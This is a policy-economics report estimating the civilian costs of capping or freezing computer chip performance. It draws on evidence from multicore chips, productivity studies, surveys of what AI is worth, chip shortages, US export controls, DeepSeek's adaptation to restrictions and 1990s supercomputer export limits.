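Chipmakers reached a technical limit in the mid-2000s. In 2002 Intel expected its processors to reach 10 gigahertz, but they overheated, and in 2004 it cancelled plans for a 4-gigahertz processor. From 2005 it sold chips with two or more processors, called cores, each no faster than before. Programs benefited only if they could divide their work among the cores, and most could not. According to *The Economic Impact of Moore’s Law* (2023), a summary from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), firms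 whose software was poorly suited to the new chips gained much less from later improvements.

The figures come from an early draft of Thompson's *Moore's Law goes Multicore*, which covers Swedish firms from 2001 to 2007 and uses a market research company's records of the software at 6,600 workplaces. Thompson asked computer scientists to rate how well each type of software divided its work across cores, then averaged the ratings for the programs at each workplace. Before the switch to multicore chips, firms with more divisible software did no better than others. Afterwards, their productivity grew 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year faster for each standard deviation increase in their rating. When Thompson tested 2002 as a false date for the switch, the effect disappeared, as it should if the new chips caused it.

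This is better evidence about a limit than the five case studies, because the change was unexpected and firms had already chosen their software. The ratings are rough, though, because only about a fifth of some 300 computer scientists answered, and the average gives a rarely used program the same weight as one that staff use all day. The design also compares firms with each other, so it shows which firms fell behind but not how much they all lost.

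The closest policy today would freeze the speed of the best single chip without limiting the number of chips. Users whose work is easy to divide among chips could buy more of them. Others would have to rewrite their programs, as the film studio DreamWorks did when its animation software stopped speeding up. The rewrite was expensive, but it made the software 70% faster. Some tasks can't be divided well, however much money is spent on them. On eight cores, the statistics program Stata ran one common calculation 6.5 times as fast and another only 1.2 times.

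### Chips and national productivity

Growth accounting divides growth in the whole economy's output into the part due to more labor, the part due to more capital, such as buildings and machines, and a remainder called total factor productivity, which is the extra output from the same inputs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024* (2026) attributes almost half of US growth to capital and about a quarter each to labor and total factor productivity. Better chips contribute to total factor productivity when they make the electronics industry more efficient, and to capital when other industries buy the resulting computers.

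The effect of computer chips on productivity was clearest around the turn of the century. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Pro-Productivity Policies for the US Economy*, report that growth in US output per hour rose from about 1.6% a year in 1973–1995 to 3.3% in 1995–2004, then fell back. Total factor productivity in making computers and electronics grew 10.3% a year during the boom and 2.2% a year after it. They consider faster progress in information technology the main cause of the boom, but also credit new ways of organizing shops and warehouses, deregulation and other changes. They think making chips raised American incomes only a little, and that the important gains came from how other companies used them.

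*Moore's Law and Economic Growth* (Azar, 2021) attributes between 12% and 19% of US productivity growth from 1960 to 2019 to electronics becoming small enough to put into cars and industrial machines. The contribution became negligible after the mid-2000s, which Azar explains by the fact that almost every industry that could use electronics already did. If so, a freeze would reduce productivity growth less now than in 1995, unless AI has opened up new uses. Azar's data end too early to check whether it has.

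Economists also disagree about whether official statistics measure the gains to users correctly. Young (2025), in *Dark Matter*, reasons that an industry that really becomes more productive should cut its prices and sell more. American industries that bought a lot of computer parts cut prices and expanded sales less than their measured productivity implied. After correcting for this, Young finds no link between using these parts and productivity growth. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?*, compare price indexes and argue instead that the statistics miss improvements in quality and so understate productivity growth in durable goods by 1.7 percentage points. Both sides accept that chips themselves improved enormously, but they disagree about how much other industries gained from them, and those are the gains a cap would put at risk.

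Chip tariffs are partly comparable to a cap. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, models how higher prices lead Americans to buy less computing equipment, which slows growth. A cap would work in much the same way, except that the government would collect no revenue.

### What AI services are worth

Most people pay little or nothing for chatbots, so sales figures miss much of their value. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked 2,000 American adults whether they would give up all such tools for a month in return for a hypothetical payment. Each person saw one amount, chosen at random between $1 and $500. From the share who accepted at each price, they estimated that the average user would want $124.50. With 115 million users, that comes to $172 billion a year, far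 above the roughly $14.2 billion that consumers worldwide paid for these services in 2025.

Individual answers varied widely around the average. Half of users would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12% refused even $500, so a minority of heavy users accounts for most of the total. The answers were hypothetical, and people often answer differently when real money is involved. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* updated the estimate and put the total at $183 billion in July 2026. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users.

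These surveys cover losing AI altogether, which might happen under a severe rollback, but a freeze would leave today's chatbots running. The rise in value per user as the models improve is a better guide to the cost of a freeze. That value rose 27% between July 2025 and March 2026, though some of the increase may reflect people learning to use the tools better.

Estimates for the whole economy differ more. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects that AI will make US output 1.5% higher by 2035 and nearly 3% higher by 2055. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a gain in total factor productivity of less than 0.66% over ten years, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*. Acemoglu's estimate depends heavily on the share of the economy's work that AI can do, because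 that share limits the gain in his method. Both forecasts rely on early evidence about AI, and today's models can do considerably more than the models available then.

Actual productivity figures don't isolate AI's effect, because too much else changes them from one year to the next. In the running review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas saw signs of that effect in revised national data in March 2026. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that growth in output per hour slowed from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.2% in 2025, while AI use was rising.

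### Ten years without cheaper computing

If the price of computing would otherwise have kept falling 30% a year, a ten-year freeze would leave it higher than it would have been by a factor of

1 / 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 35

Nobody's bill would rise 35-fold. Users would keep paying today's price for something that would otherwise have cost a thirty-fifth as much.

The result depends heavily on the rate. Epoch AI calculates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. An older Epoch AI estimate was 30% a year. This is slower than the rate in the example, despite the similar figure, because 30% more computing per dollar means a price fall of only 23%.

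| Yearly gain in performance per dollar | Yearly price fall | Price gap after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (older estimate) | 23% | 14 times |
| 36% (low end since 2023) | 26% | 22 times |
| 43% (the example) | 30% | 35 times |
| 49% (central estimate since 2023) | 33% | 54 times |
| 66% (high end since 2023) | 40% | 159 times |

A 30% fall is close to the current rate, though three years of data are little evidence for a ten-year projection. Progress is also uneven. Performance per dollar barely moved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips became dominant.

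Users would lose much less than the price gap suggests, because they run the most valuable calculations first and each further one adds less. By Thompson and colleagues' equation, if a weather service on a fixed budget missed a 35-fold increase in computing power, its three-day forecasts would be about half a degree Fahrenheit less accurate. A chess program would be about 375 Elo points weaker. The pattern is similar in the wider economy. According to Thompson, processor performance improved 52% a year until about 2003, which made processors roughly 30 times as fast over the boom of 1995–2004. Output per hour grew by a third in those years, from all causes combined.

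Economists put a money value on the loss by asking how much more computing people would have bought as it got cheaper. Suppose a company spends S a year on computing, and let x be the price as a fraction of today's. If each 1% fall in price leads it to buy about ε% more, the yearly loss by the tenth year is

loss = S × ∫ x^(−ε) dx, with x running from 1/35 to 1

| Response to a price 35 times lower | ε | Yearly loss by year ten |
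|---|---|---|
| Buys the same amount of computing | 0 | 0.97 × S |
| Spends the same, so buys 35 times as much | 1 | 3.6 × S |
| Spends 6 times as much | 1.5 | 9.9 × S |
| Spends 35 times as much | 2 | 34 × S |

A company that spends $1 million a year on computing whatever the price would lose about $3.6 million a year by the tenth year. The loss would approach 35 times current spending only if cheaper computing would have led the company to spend 35 times as much. AI chip sales were about $195 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures. By the tenth year, a freeze on those chips would cost their users about $700 billion a year if ε is 1, and about $1.9 trillion a year if ε is 1.5. The world economy is more than $110 trillion a year.

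Those totals are probably too low for AI, because they assume people never discover new uses for computing. Quarterly spending on AI chips rose from under $4 billion in early 2023 to $60 billion in late 2025, far more than falling prices can explain. New uses also tend to arrive all at once. Three-dimensional seismic surveys, which roughly doubled oil companies' chance of drilling a successful well, became practical only in the early 1980s. A 1975 forecast that extended the existing trend would have missed them. Weather services now want forecasts with cells one kilometer across, which by one estimate would take 2,000 times today's computing power. If prices fell 30% a year, current budgets would cover that in about 21 years. Under a freeze, forecasters would need a much larger budget or a different method.

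Better software would make up for part of the loss. *The Price of Progress* (2025), which Thompson also co-authored, finds that the price of reaching a given score on AI tests has fallen five- to tenfold a year. Cheaper hardware accounts for about 1.5-fold of that, and the remaining three- to sevenfold comes from better algorithms and competition among suppliers. Much of that remainder could continue on frozen chips, so AI would still get cheaper and better for users. They would nevertheless be worse off than without the freeze, since they would have had the better software anyway. The gap narrows only if slow hardware pushes programmers to try harder, as the DreamWorks case suggests it does. But developers need chips to test new algorithms, so a tight cap could also slow software progress.

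### AI's value and AI's risk

The value of AI itself is the hardest to account for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' $172 billion estimate includes what people would pay to keep a tool that writes code and explains technical subjects, and the same abilities can help someone attack a computer network. The estimate leaves out harm to third parties, as well as wider benefits such as faster scientific discovery. Counting the full $172 billion against a cap while ignoring misuse would overstate the cap's cost. Some supporters of a cap understate it when they say that consumers would lose little except AI, because AI itself would be a large loss to millions of people.

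It is also hard to find a level at which freezing computing power would keep AI's benefits and remove its dangers. At the lower rate in *The Price of Progress*, three years of improvement in everything except hardware would reduce the cost of a given AI ability by about as much as ten years of falling chip prices. Attackers would benefit from that as much as anyone else. If a freeze did little harm to ordinary users because software kept improving, it would also do little to hold back misuse. A freeze strict enough to stop AI from improving would deny users most of the growth in its value.

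## What shortages and export bans have cost

The economic estimates come mostly from decades in which computing power kept growing, so shortages and export bans are better evidence of what happens when supply falls. Over the past ten years, buyers have faced large shortages of car chips, graphics cards and memory, and the United States has added hundreds of Chinese companies and universities to its export control lists. Each of these events differs from a chip cap in important ways.

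### Cars, 2020 to 2022

Carmakers cancelled chip orders in spring 2020, when the pandemic closed showrooms. Chip factories sold the spare capacity to makers of laptops and games consoles. Car sales recovered within months, but by then the factories were full, and a chip takes about three months to make. In early 2021 a winter storm stopped production at chip factories in Texas, and a fire damaged another in Japan.

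In September 2021 the consulting firm AlixPartners (2021) forecast that the chip shortage would cut car production by 7.7 million vehicles and cost the industry $210 billion in revenue that year, nearly twice its forecast from May. Carmakers had used up their stockpiles by then, and other industries had no chips to spare, according to The Japan Times (2021). S&P Global Mobility, which tracks car production, later estimated a larger loss of more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021, and another 3 million in 2022. Carmakers built about 77 million cars and light trucks in 2021, so they lost roughly one in nine of those they would otherwise have made. The US Commerce Department estimated that the shortage cost the American economy about $240 billion in 2021, or 1% of output.

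Lost revenue is a poor measure of who bore the financial cost of the chip shortage. Carmakers put their scarce chips into their most profitable models and raised prices, and General Motors reported record operating profits for 2021. Buyers of cheaper cars did worse, as used cars in the United States cost 40% more in January 2022 than a year earlier.

Manufacturers also redesigned products to use fewer or different chips. Tesla developed 19 new versions of its controllers. Peugeot went back from digital speedometers to dials in one model. ResMed, which makes breathing machines for people with sleep apnea, released a version without the part that sends data to the doctor over the phone network.

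Most of the chips missing in the car shortage were cheap controllers and power chips made with old technology, which perform far below any proposed cap. A car also can't leave the factory without its brake controller, whereas users under a cap could usually buy a slower chip. So although people often cite the shortage as a warning about restricting chips, the $210 billion doesn't show what a performance cap would cost. It is more relevant to proposals to close the most advanced chip factories, because designers of phone and laptop chips would then need space in older factories, where they could outbid carmakers as they did in 2020.

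### Graphics cards and cryptocurrency

The graphics-card shortages affected the same products that a low cap would cover. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, used to pay people, called miners, whose computers solved a mathematical puzzle. Its designers made the puzzle depend on memory bandwidth so that special-purpose chips would have little advantage. This made gaming cards very good at solving it. Whenever the currency's price rose, a card could earn back its cost within months, and miners bought as many as they could find.

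Jon Peddie Research estimated that cryptocurrency miners bought more than three million graphics cards (GPUs) in 2017, worth $776 million. Radio astronomers, who use GPUs to sort telescope signals into many narrow frequency channels, were among those affected by the shortage. In February 2018 Dan Werthimer, who searches for signals from extraterrestrial civilizations at the University of California, Berkeley, told the BBC that his team wanted the latest GPUs for two observatories and couldn't get them. Aaron Parsons, also at Berkeley, said that the price of the cards for a telescope studying the early universe had doubled from $500 to $1,000. The increase added about $32,000 to the project's costs, which it covered from its reserve fund.

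The next shortage lasted from late 2020 until 2022, and the pandemic made it worse because people stuck at home were also buying games. Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought 700,000 mid-range and high-end GPUs in the first quarter of 2021. In May 2021 the German website 3DCenter found Nvidia's newest cards selling in Germany and Austria for about three times their list price. Prices fell as cryptocurrencies crashed in 2022. That September, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and miners then sold their used cards cheaply.

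These episodes show that shortages of gaming cards affect scientific research, but nobody seems to have measured how much research they delayed or prevented. The astronomers' accounts suggest that laboratories paid higher prices if they could afford to and otherwise waited. Under a legal cap, a laboratory couldn't get a restricted card even by paying double.

The shortages were also temporary, so they probably understate the long-run loss from a cap. A gamer who kept an old card for 18 months lost much less than one who could never replace it. But the shortages probably overstate the disruption in a cap's first year, because they came suddenly, while a government could announce a cap years ahead and give people time to prepare.

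### Memory and AI data centers

AI companies are outbidding consumers for memory in the shortage that began in late 2025. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and a gigabyte of it takes up about three times as much factory capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The same few companies make both kinds. One of them, Micron, announced in December 2025 that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand.

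Phone makers now pay about four and a half times as much for memory as they did a year earlier, according to *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026) by the market research firm IDC. IDC counted 255.3 million phones shipped in the third quarter of 2026, 22% fewer than a year earlier, and reported that many people were keeping their old phones longer. PC shipments fell by more than 20% in the same quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *PC shipments tumble over 20% in 3Q26 as chip shortages bite*.

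IDC expects the shortage to last through 2027. TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026) reports IDC's latest forecasts. The 2025 totals below are calculated from the percentage changes, and the last row is the difference between the two rows above it.

| Millions shipped | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCs | about 296 | 255 | 227 |
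| All smartphones | about 1,270 | 1,090 | 953 |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 | not given | about 180 |
| Smartphones at $200 or more | about 735 | not given | about 773 |

All of the expected fall in phone sales is in phones under $200. Sales of more expensive phones are expected to rise slightly, though partly because phones that used to cost $180 will now cost more than $200. As in the car shortage, manufacturers are putting scarce parts into their most profitable products, and people with the least to spend are going without.

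The loss of cheap phones also raises the average price. In August, IDC expected an average of $581 for 2026, 27.6% more than in 2025 (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*). IDC also forecasts an average of $682 for 2027, up 16.5% on the year (reported by Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). Together, these forecasts imply that the average phone will cost about 50% more in 2027 than in 2025. But forecasts in this market change quickly. Between August and December, IDC reduced its predicted fall in 2026 phone shipments from 16.7% to 14%.

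Sales of graphics cards have been less predictable. *Desktop GPU Shipments Surge To 4-Year High* (Lilly, 2026) reports that shipments of desktop cards reached 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, a four-year high, as buyers rushed to get ahead of price rises. They fell 9.9% to 11.2 million in the next quarter, while shipments of data-center boards rose 29%, according to *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026). Some of that fall reflects people having bought early, so it is weak evidence of how many gamers went without.

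Delayed products are a less visible loss. Nvidia had reportedly finished its RTX 50 Super gaming cards by July 2026 but was holding them back because of memory prices (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia RTX 50 Super GPUs are reportedly ready, but stuck in limbo*). The new cards use 3-gigabyte memory modules, which cost two to three times as much as the 2-gigabyte modules in existing cards. The RTX 5080 has eight modules, so the larger ones would raise its memory from 16 to 24 gigabytes, which would matter to a laboratory whose model doesn't fit in 16. TechRadar's *'They don't want to sell you powerful cards, it's that simple'* relays a later rumor that Nvidia has dropped the RTX 5080 Super.

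Gaming cards may soon become even scarcer. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Reportedly Cuts Gaming GPU Supply by Up to 30%*, repeats a claim from a Chinese distributors' forum that Nvidia will supply 20% to 30% fewer gaming GPUs from November 2026 to January 2027. Nvidia has not confirmed the claim, and the cut may apply only to China. One American seller was asking more than $6,200 for an RTX 5090, over three times the official price, and manufacturers were reportedly steering distributors toward the much older RTX 3050 and 3060.

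This shortage is a reason to favor a cap that applies only to data-center AI chips. IDC estimates that AI customers have secured about half of the available memory production capacity. If a cap reduced their orders, memory companies could make more memory for phones, PCs and gaming cards, though converting the factories would take time. Consumers would lose some AI services but get cheaper devices. If the cap also covered gaming cards, people who buy those cards would not get this benefit.

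### What export controls cost American suppliers

Export bans resemble a cap more than shortages do, because a government imposes them and they can last for years. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured what such bans cost the American companies that had sold to the restricted buyers.

The researchers matched the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes that the US government had put on its export control lists with a database of who supplies whom. They found 156 American suppliers with usable stock prices that had a customer on the lists. Some suppliers had several customers listed, or had the same customer listed more than once, which gave 250 events between 2010 and 2022.

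For each event, they estimated how the supplier's stock normally moved with the market and then calculated

abnormal return = actual return − return expected from the market's movements

The suppliers' stocks moved normally in the 10 trading days before the announcement, then fell by an average of 2.5% more than expected over the next 20 days, with most of the drop coming within a few days. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, and all 156 together about $130 billion.

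The researchers also followed suppliers for three years before and after their customer was listed, and compared them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that sold to unlisted Chinese customers.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Change after the listing |
|---|---|
| Revenue | down 8.6% |
| Employees | down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | down by 25% of its average |
| Capital spending | no significant change |
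| New Chinese customers | down 60% to 68% |
| American customers | no significant change |

Banks lent these suppliers less in term loans, charged them higher interest and wanted the money back sooner. Credit lines didn't change.

Many suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that were not on any list. Crosignani and colleagues think the suppliers feared that these customers would be listed next, or would resell the goods to a listed company and get the supplier into trouble. An unclear cap on chips could have a similar effect, because sellers who are unsure where the limit lies may refuse legal sales. A university, for example, might have trouble buying a permitted chip if the seller could face a penalty for misjudging how it would be used.

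The comparison with similar companies makes this good evidence that the listings caused the losses. The three-year comparison may exaggerate them because it leaves out 17 suppliers whose stock did not fall most at their customer's first listing, though including them gave similar but less precise results. The $130 billion is a one-time fall in the companies' market value, so it can't be compared directly with yearly losses.

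Most of the listings in the study restricted sales to a named buyer rather than limiting a chip's performance, and they covered many goods besides chips. The study also measures losses to sellers, whereas a cap's effect on civilians depends mainly on losses to users. Many of the listed Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers did not fall significantly. Suppliers outside the United States earned more after the listings, which means that part of the business American suppliers lost went to them. Under a worldwide cap, no other supplier could make the forbidden sale.

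### Nvidia's H20 chip

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the US tightened its export limits in October 2023. The chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, about a seventh of the H100's, but its memory is larger and faster. It is therefore weak for training but quite good for running finished models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell even the H20 to China.

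Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025), less than the $5.5 billion it had expected (Fortune, 2025). It was also unable to ship $2.5 billion of H20 orders that quarter, and it expected to lose another $8 billion in sales in the next.

Nvidia's sales to other customers soon outweighed these large sums. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026, twice as much as a year earlier. At that rate, the $4.5 billion charge equals about three and a half days of sales. A customer outside China bought about $650 million of H20s in mid-2025, which let Nvidia reverse $180 million of the charge.

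An export ban shifts sales to other customers without reducing the world's supply of chips. Factory space that would have made H20s can make chips for American data centers, where demand has exceeded supply for years. The charge is therefore a poor guide to what Nvidia would lose under a limit on production or worldwide sales. A ban on sales to China may even benefit customers elsewhere, because it leaves more chips for them.

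### Models of a full cut-off

Industry groups have paid for estimates of what would happen if American chip companies lost the Chinese market altogether. The Boston Consulting Group produced one in 2020 for the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group. The research firm Rhodium Group worked on another in 2021 with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The think tank ITIF, whose funders include technology companies, published its own in 2025.

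| Model | Funding | Estimated loss to the US chip industry |
|---|---|---|
| Boston Consulting Group (2020) | Semiconductor Industry Association | 37% of revenue and 18 percentage points of world market share within three to five years |
| Rhodium Group (2021) | US Chamber of Commerce | $54 billion to $124 billion in output, with more than 100,000 jobs at risk |
| ITIF (2025) | General funders, including technology companies | $77 billion in sales in the first year, and a 24% cut in research spending |

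All of these funders represent or include companies that want to keep selling to China, but that alone doesn't make the estimates wrong. The estimates rest on the argument that chip companies pay for research out of their sales, so if they lose Chinese sales, they cut research, their products fall behind, and they lose customers elsewhere. The New York Fed study supports the first step, since affected suppliers did lose revenue. But they kept up their capital spending, which suggests they still expected to grow.

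The models' results also depend on the rest of the market. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero, yet its total sales doubled over the following year. A forecast made in 2020 could hardly have allowed for the AI boom, without which Nvidia's losses in China would have been much harder to absorb.

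Not all academic models show a loss. In a 2024 model by Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman, cited by Crosignani and colleagues, broad restrictions on chips could make Americans better off overall. That model accounts for the technology that trade transfers to a competitor. Industry models include lost sales and research but give little weight to this transfer. Neither approach covers the effects on a hospital or weather service that has to use slower chips, so none of these totals can be used as an estimate of civilian losses under a cap.

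### How Chinese companies adapted

China's AI companies are the closest example of users being cut off from the best chips for years. They have improved their software, bought Chinese chips and obtained American ones through smugglers.

*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that controls on hardware alone will largely fail to slow China's AI. One reason is smuggling, which is reportedly widespread, with Malaysia and Singapore among the alleged routes. The paper gives more weight to efficiency. Its main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong open-weight model at a much lower price than its American competitors.

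DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, according to the account the company published in December 2024. The H800 does AI arithmetic as fast as the H100 but exchanges data with neighboring chips at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 900. DeepSeek's engineers designed the model to use only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, did much of the arithmetic at 8 bits, and scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while they calculated. They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the data traffic. The training run took about two months.

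DeepSeek therefore lost the use of about 15% of each chip's processing units to the slow links, and had to do a lot of skilled engineering. This was a substantial burden, but a company with such good engineers could manage it. A hospital or a small laboratory would find it much harder to rewrite its software at that level, though it could use methods that others had published.

DeepSeek's success is weaker evidence about stricter limits, because Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, and those chips did arithmetic as fast as any on the American market at the time. Chatham House itself accepts that the controls appear to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies.

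People at those companies say the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese news outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. In February 2025 DeepSeek temporarily stopped letting business customers add credit to their accounts because it was short of server capacity. In its report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model has less knowledge of the world than the leading American ones because it was trained with less computing power. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of the team's computing power, while American competitors could devote huge amounts to research. These people may want sympathy or looser rules, but in the V3.2 report DeepSeek was also admitting a weakness in its own product.

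Chinese chips have filled only part of the gap. Huawei makes up for slower chips by linking more of them. SemiAnalysis calculates that a Huawei system of 384 chips does about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's 72-chip rack but uses almost four times as much electricity. That is more than twice as much electricity for the same amount of computing. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, failed, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's for inference.

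Greater efficiency has not closed the gap between Chinese and American companies, partly because DeepSeek publishes its methods and competitors with more chips can get more out of them. Under a worldwide cap no company would have that advantage, but ordinary users would still need more electricity and engineering for the same work, and would have less computing left for research after serving customers, as Chinese companies do now.

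## How governments have separated civilian from dangerous hardware

The export limits that pushed DeepSeek onto slower chips did not restrict most gaming cards and office computers, as American officials intended. Governments have tried to separate civilian from dangerous hardware since the Cold War, based on a machine's speed, its buyer, the market it was made for and the size of the order. Each method has allowed some dangerous uses or restricted some harmless ones.

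### Supercomputers in the 1990s

Until the mid-1980s the United States controlled nearly all computer exports to communist countries, and officials weighed civilian needs one sale at a time. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study for the US government, recounts that the Ford administration let the Soviet oil and gas industries buy American computers. Officials also approved sales for Soviet air traffic control and a truck factory. The Carter and Reagan administrations later cancelled some sales in response to the invasion of Afghanistan and Soviet human rights policies.

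Personal computers made this approach impractical because manufacturers in many countries were selling them by the million. In January 1985 the Commerce Department stopped restricting the simplest models and concentrated on faster machines. In 1991 the United States and Japan, the main makers of supercomputers, set the threshold for "fast" at 195 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Like today's total processing performance (TPP), MTOPS measured the hardware's theoretical performance, regardless of how its owner used it.

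President George H. W. Bush's administration wanted to keep these computers out of foreign programs for nuclear weapons, missiles, codebreaking and anti-submarine warfare. Civilian buyers in many countries could still get one if they accepted safeguards, which might include round-the-clock surveillance, checks on what the computer had run and limits on who could use it.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration began setting different limits on computer exports to civilian and military buyers, according to *Export Controls* (1998), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no license, and those to most of Latin America, Africa and Southeast Asia needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS (million theoretical operations per second). For about 50 countries that worried officials more, including Russia, China, India and Israel, the limit depended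 on whether the buyer was civilian or military. Exports to a few countries, such as Iran and Libya, were practically banned.

The limits for those 50 countries rose almost a thousandfold in 11 years, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) and official notices from the time.

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
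|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, rising to 6,500 in January 2000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government had to keep raising the limits because ordinary computers kept reaching them. By 1999 it had promised to review them every six months (Federal Register, 2000). Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, so many of them would have needed a license for export to a Chinese university eight years earlier. The 2002 limit was reportedly based on a popular server that would reach 190,000 MTOPS with 32 of Intel's new processors. That is 0.19 trillion operations per second, far less than an RTX 5090 gaming card can do today even in 64-bit arithmetic, which it does slowly.

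The 1996 rules made exporting much easier, and the government issued 42 computer export licenses in 1997, down from 395 in fiscal year 1995. But sellers now had to decide for themselves whether a customer was civilian, and in China they often lacked the information to tell. Seventeen American computers went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty and was fined $8.5 million. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the IBM machines to a new commercial computing center in the same town. A Sun Microsystems computer turned up at a Chinese military research institute after a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold it without a license.

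Inspections helped little. GAO pointed out that a visit could confirm where a computer was but not what it was calculating. China refused such visits until 1998, and in January 2002 American inspectors had a backlog of about 700 visits.

### A limit between two bounds

Goodman and colleagues worked out a way to test whether any speed limit could make sense. They started from three conditions. Some dangerous work must need a fast computer, some hostile country must be capable of doing that work, and officials must be able to keep the computer from it. The first and last conditions set an upper and a lower bound:

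lower bound = the faster of (a) the best computer that officials cannot stop from spreading and (b) the best computer that countries of concern already have

upper bound = the slowest computer that can do some dangerous job that a computer at the lower bound cannot

A limit below the lower bound burdens ordinary buyers without stopping anyone, while a limit above the upper bound leaves uncontrolled some computers that are needed for dangerous work. If no dangerous work needs a computer above the lower bound, the control has no purpose.

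For the lower bound, Goodman and colleagues looked at how small and cheap each computer was, how many the maker had sold and through which dealers, and how easily an owner could upgrade it. They assumed that officials lost control of a model about two years after its launch, as the first owners replaced their machines and the maker lost track of the old ones. For the upper bound, they asked people who ran military programs what the smallest computer was that would do the job. They also used a Pentagon database of about 700 applications.

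Often the deadline determined the answer. A computer that breaks a code in a month is useless if the message matters only today.

| Period | Lower bound (MTOPS) | Next group of dangerous uses (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1995 | 4,000 to 5,000 | about 7,000: developing sonar sensors, processing radar images |
| Late 1996 or 1997 | about 7,500 | about 10,000: military weather forecasts, simulating nuclear blasts |
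| Before 2000 | over 16,000 | scattered uses, such as a new towed sonar at 120,000 or more |

In 1995, then, a limit between 5,000 and 7,000 passed the test. The government chose 7,000 for civilian buyers, the top of that range. Its limit for military buyers was 2,000, which was below the range, and officials couldn't explain to GAO how they chose it.

To choose a limit within the range the test allows, Goodman and colleagues suggested counting ordinary sales as well as dangerous uses. Ideally, the limit would be just above a speed at which many civilians buy computers and just below one that many weapons programs need. By 1995, sellers had sold only a few dozen computers between 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, for millions of dollars each, so controlling them affected few people. Goodman and colleagues expected the price to fall below $1 million within one to three years, which would bring in many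 more buyers. A fixed limit therefore affects more civilians every year.

Most of the dangerous work could already be done on computers that no control could reach. Their 1995 survey covered about 600 military research and testing applications, and many of them needed less than 1,000 MTOPS. Designers of a first nuclear weapon needed only personal computers, and codebreakers could divide their work among many ordinary machines. Better algorithms also kept reducing the computing power each job needed. Goodman, Wolcott and Homer concluded in a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), that controls were still workable but "much weaker than in the past".

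GAO objected to the lower bound because it found no evidence in the 1995 study that computers of 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were beyond control. The study's estimates of how many units would make tracking difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand, and it never calculated what better tracking would cost. American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market, and GAO found that Russia and China couldn't readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS elsewhere without restrictions. If GAO was right, the government had given up a control that still worked. The Energy Department concluded in 1998 that India and Pakistan, which had just tested nuclear weapons, might now make better use of computers between 1,000 and 4,000 MTOPS.

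Within a few years it mattered much less who was right, because buyers could link cheap computers together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reported that clusters built from ordinary parts had reached speeds of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. It called the whole control system ineffective. Clusters were harder to use than supercomputers, because their owners had to schedule programs and move data by hand where a supercomputer's maker would have supplied software. A well-staffed weapons laboratory could handle that extra work more easily than most civilian users.

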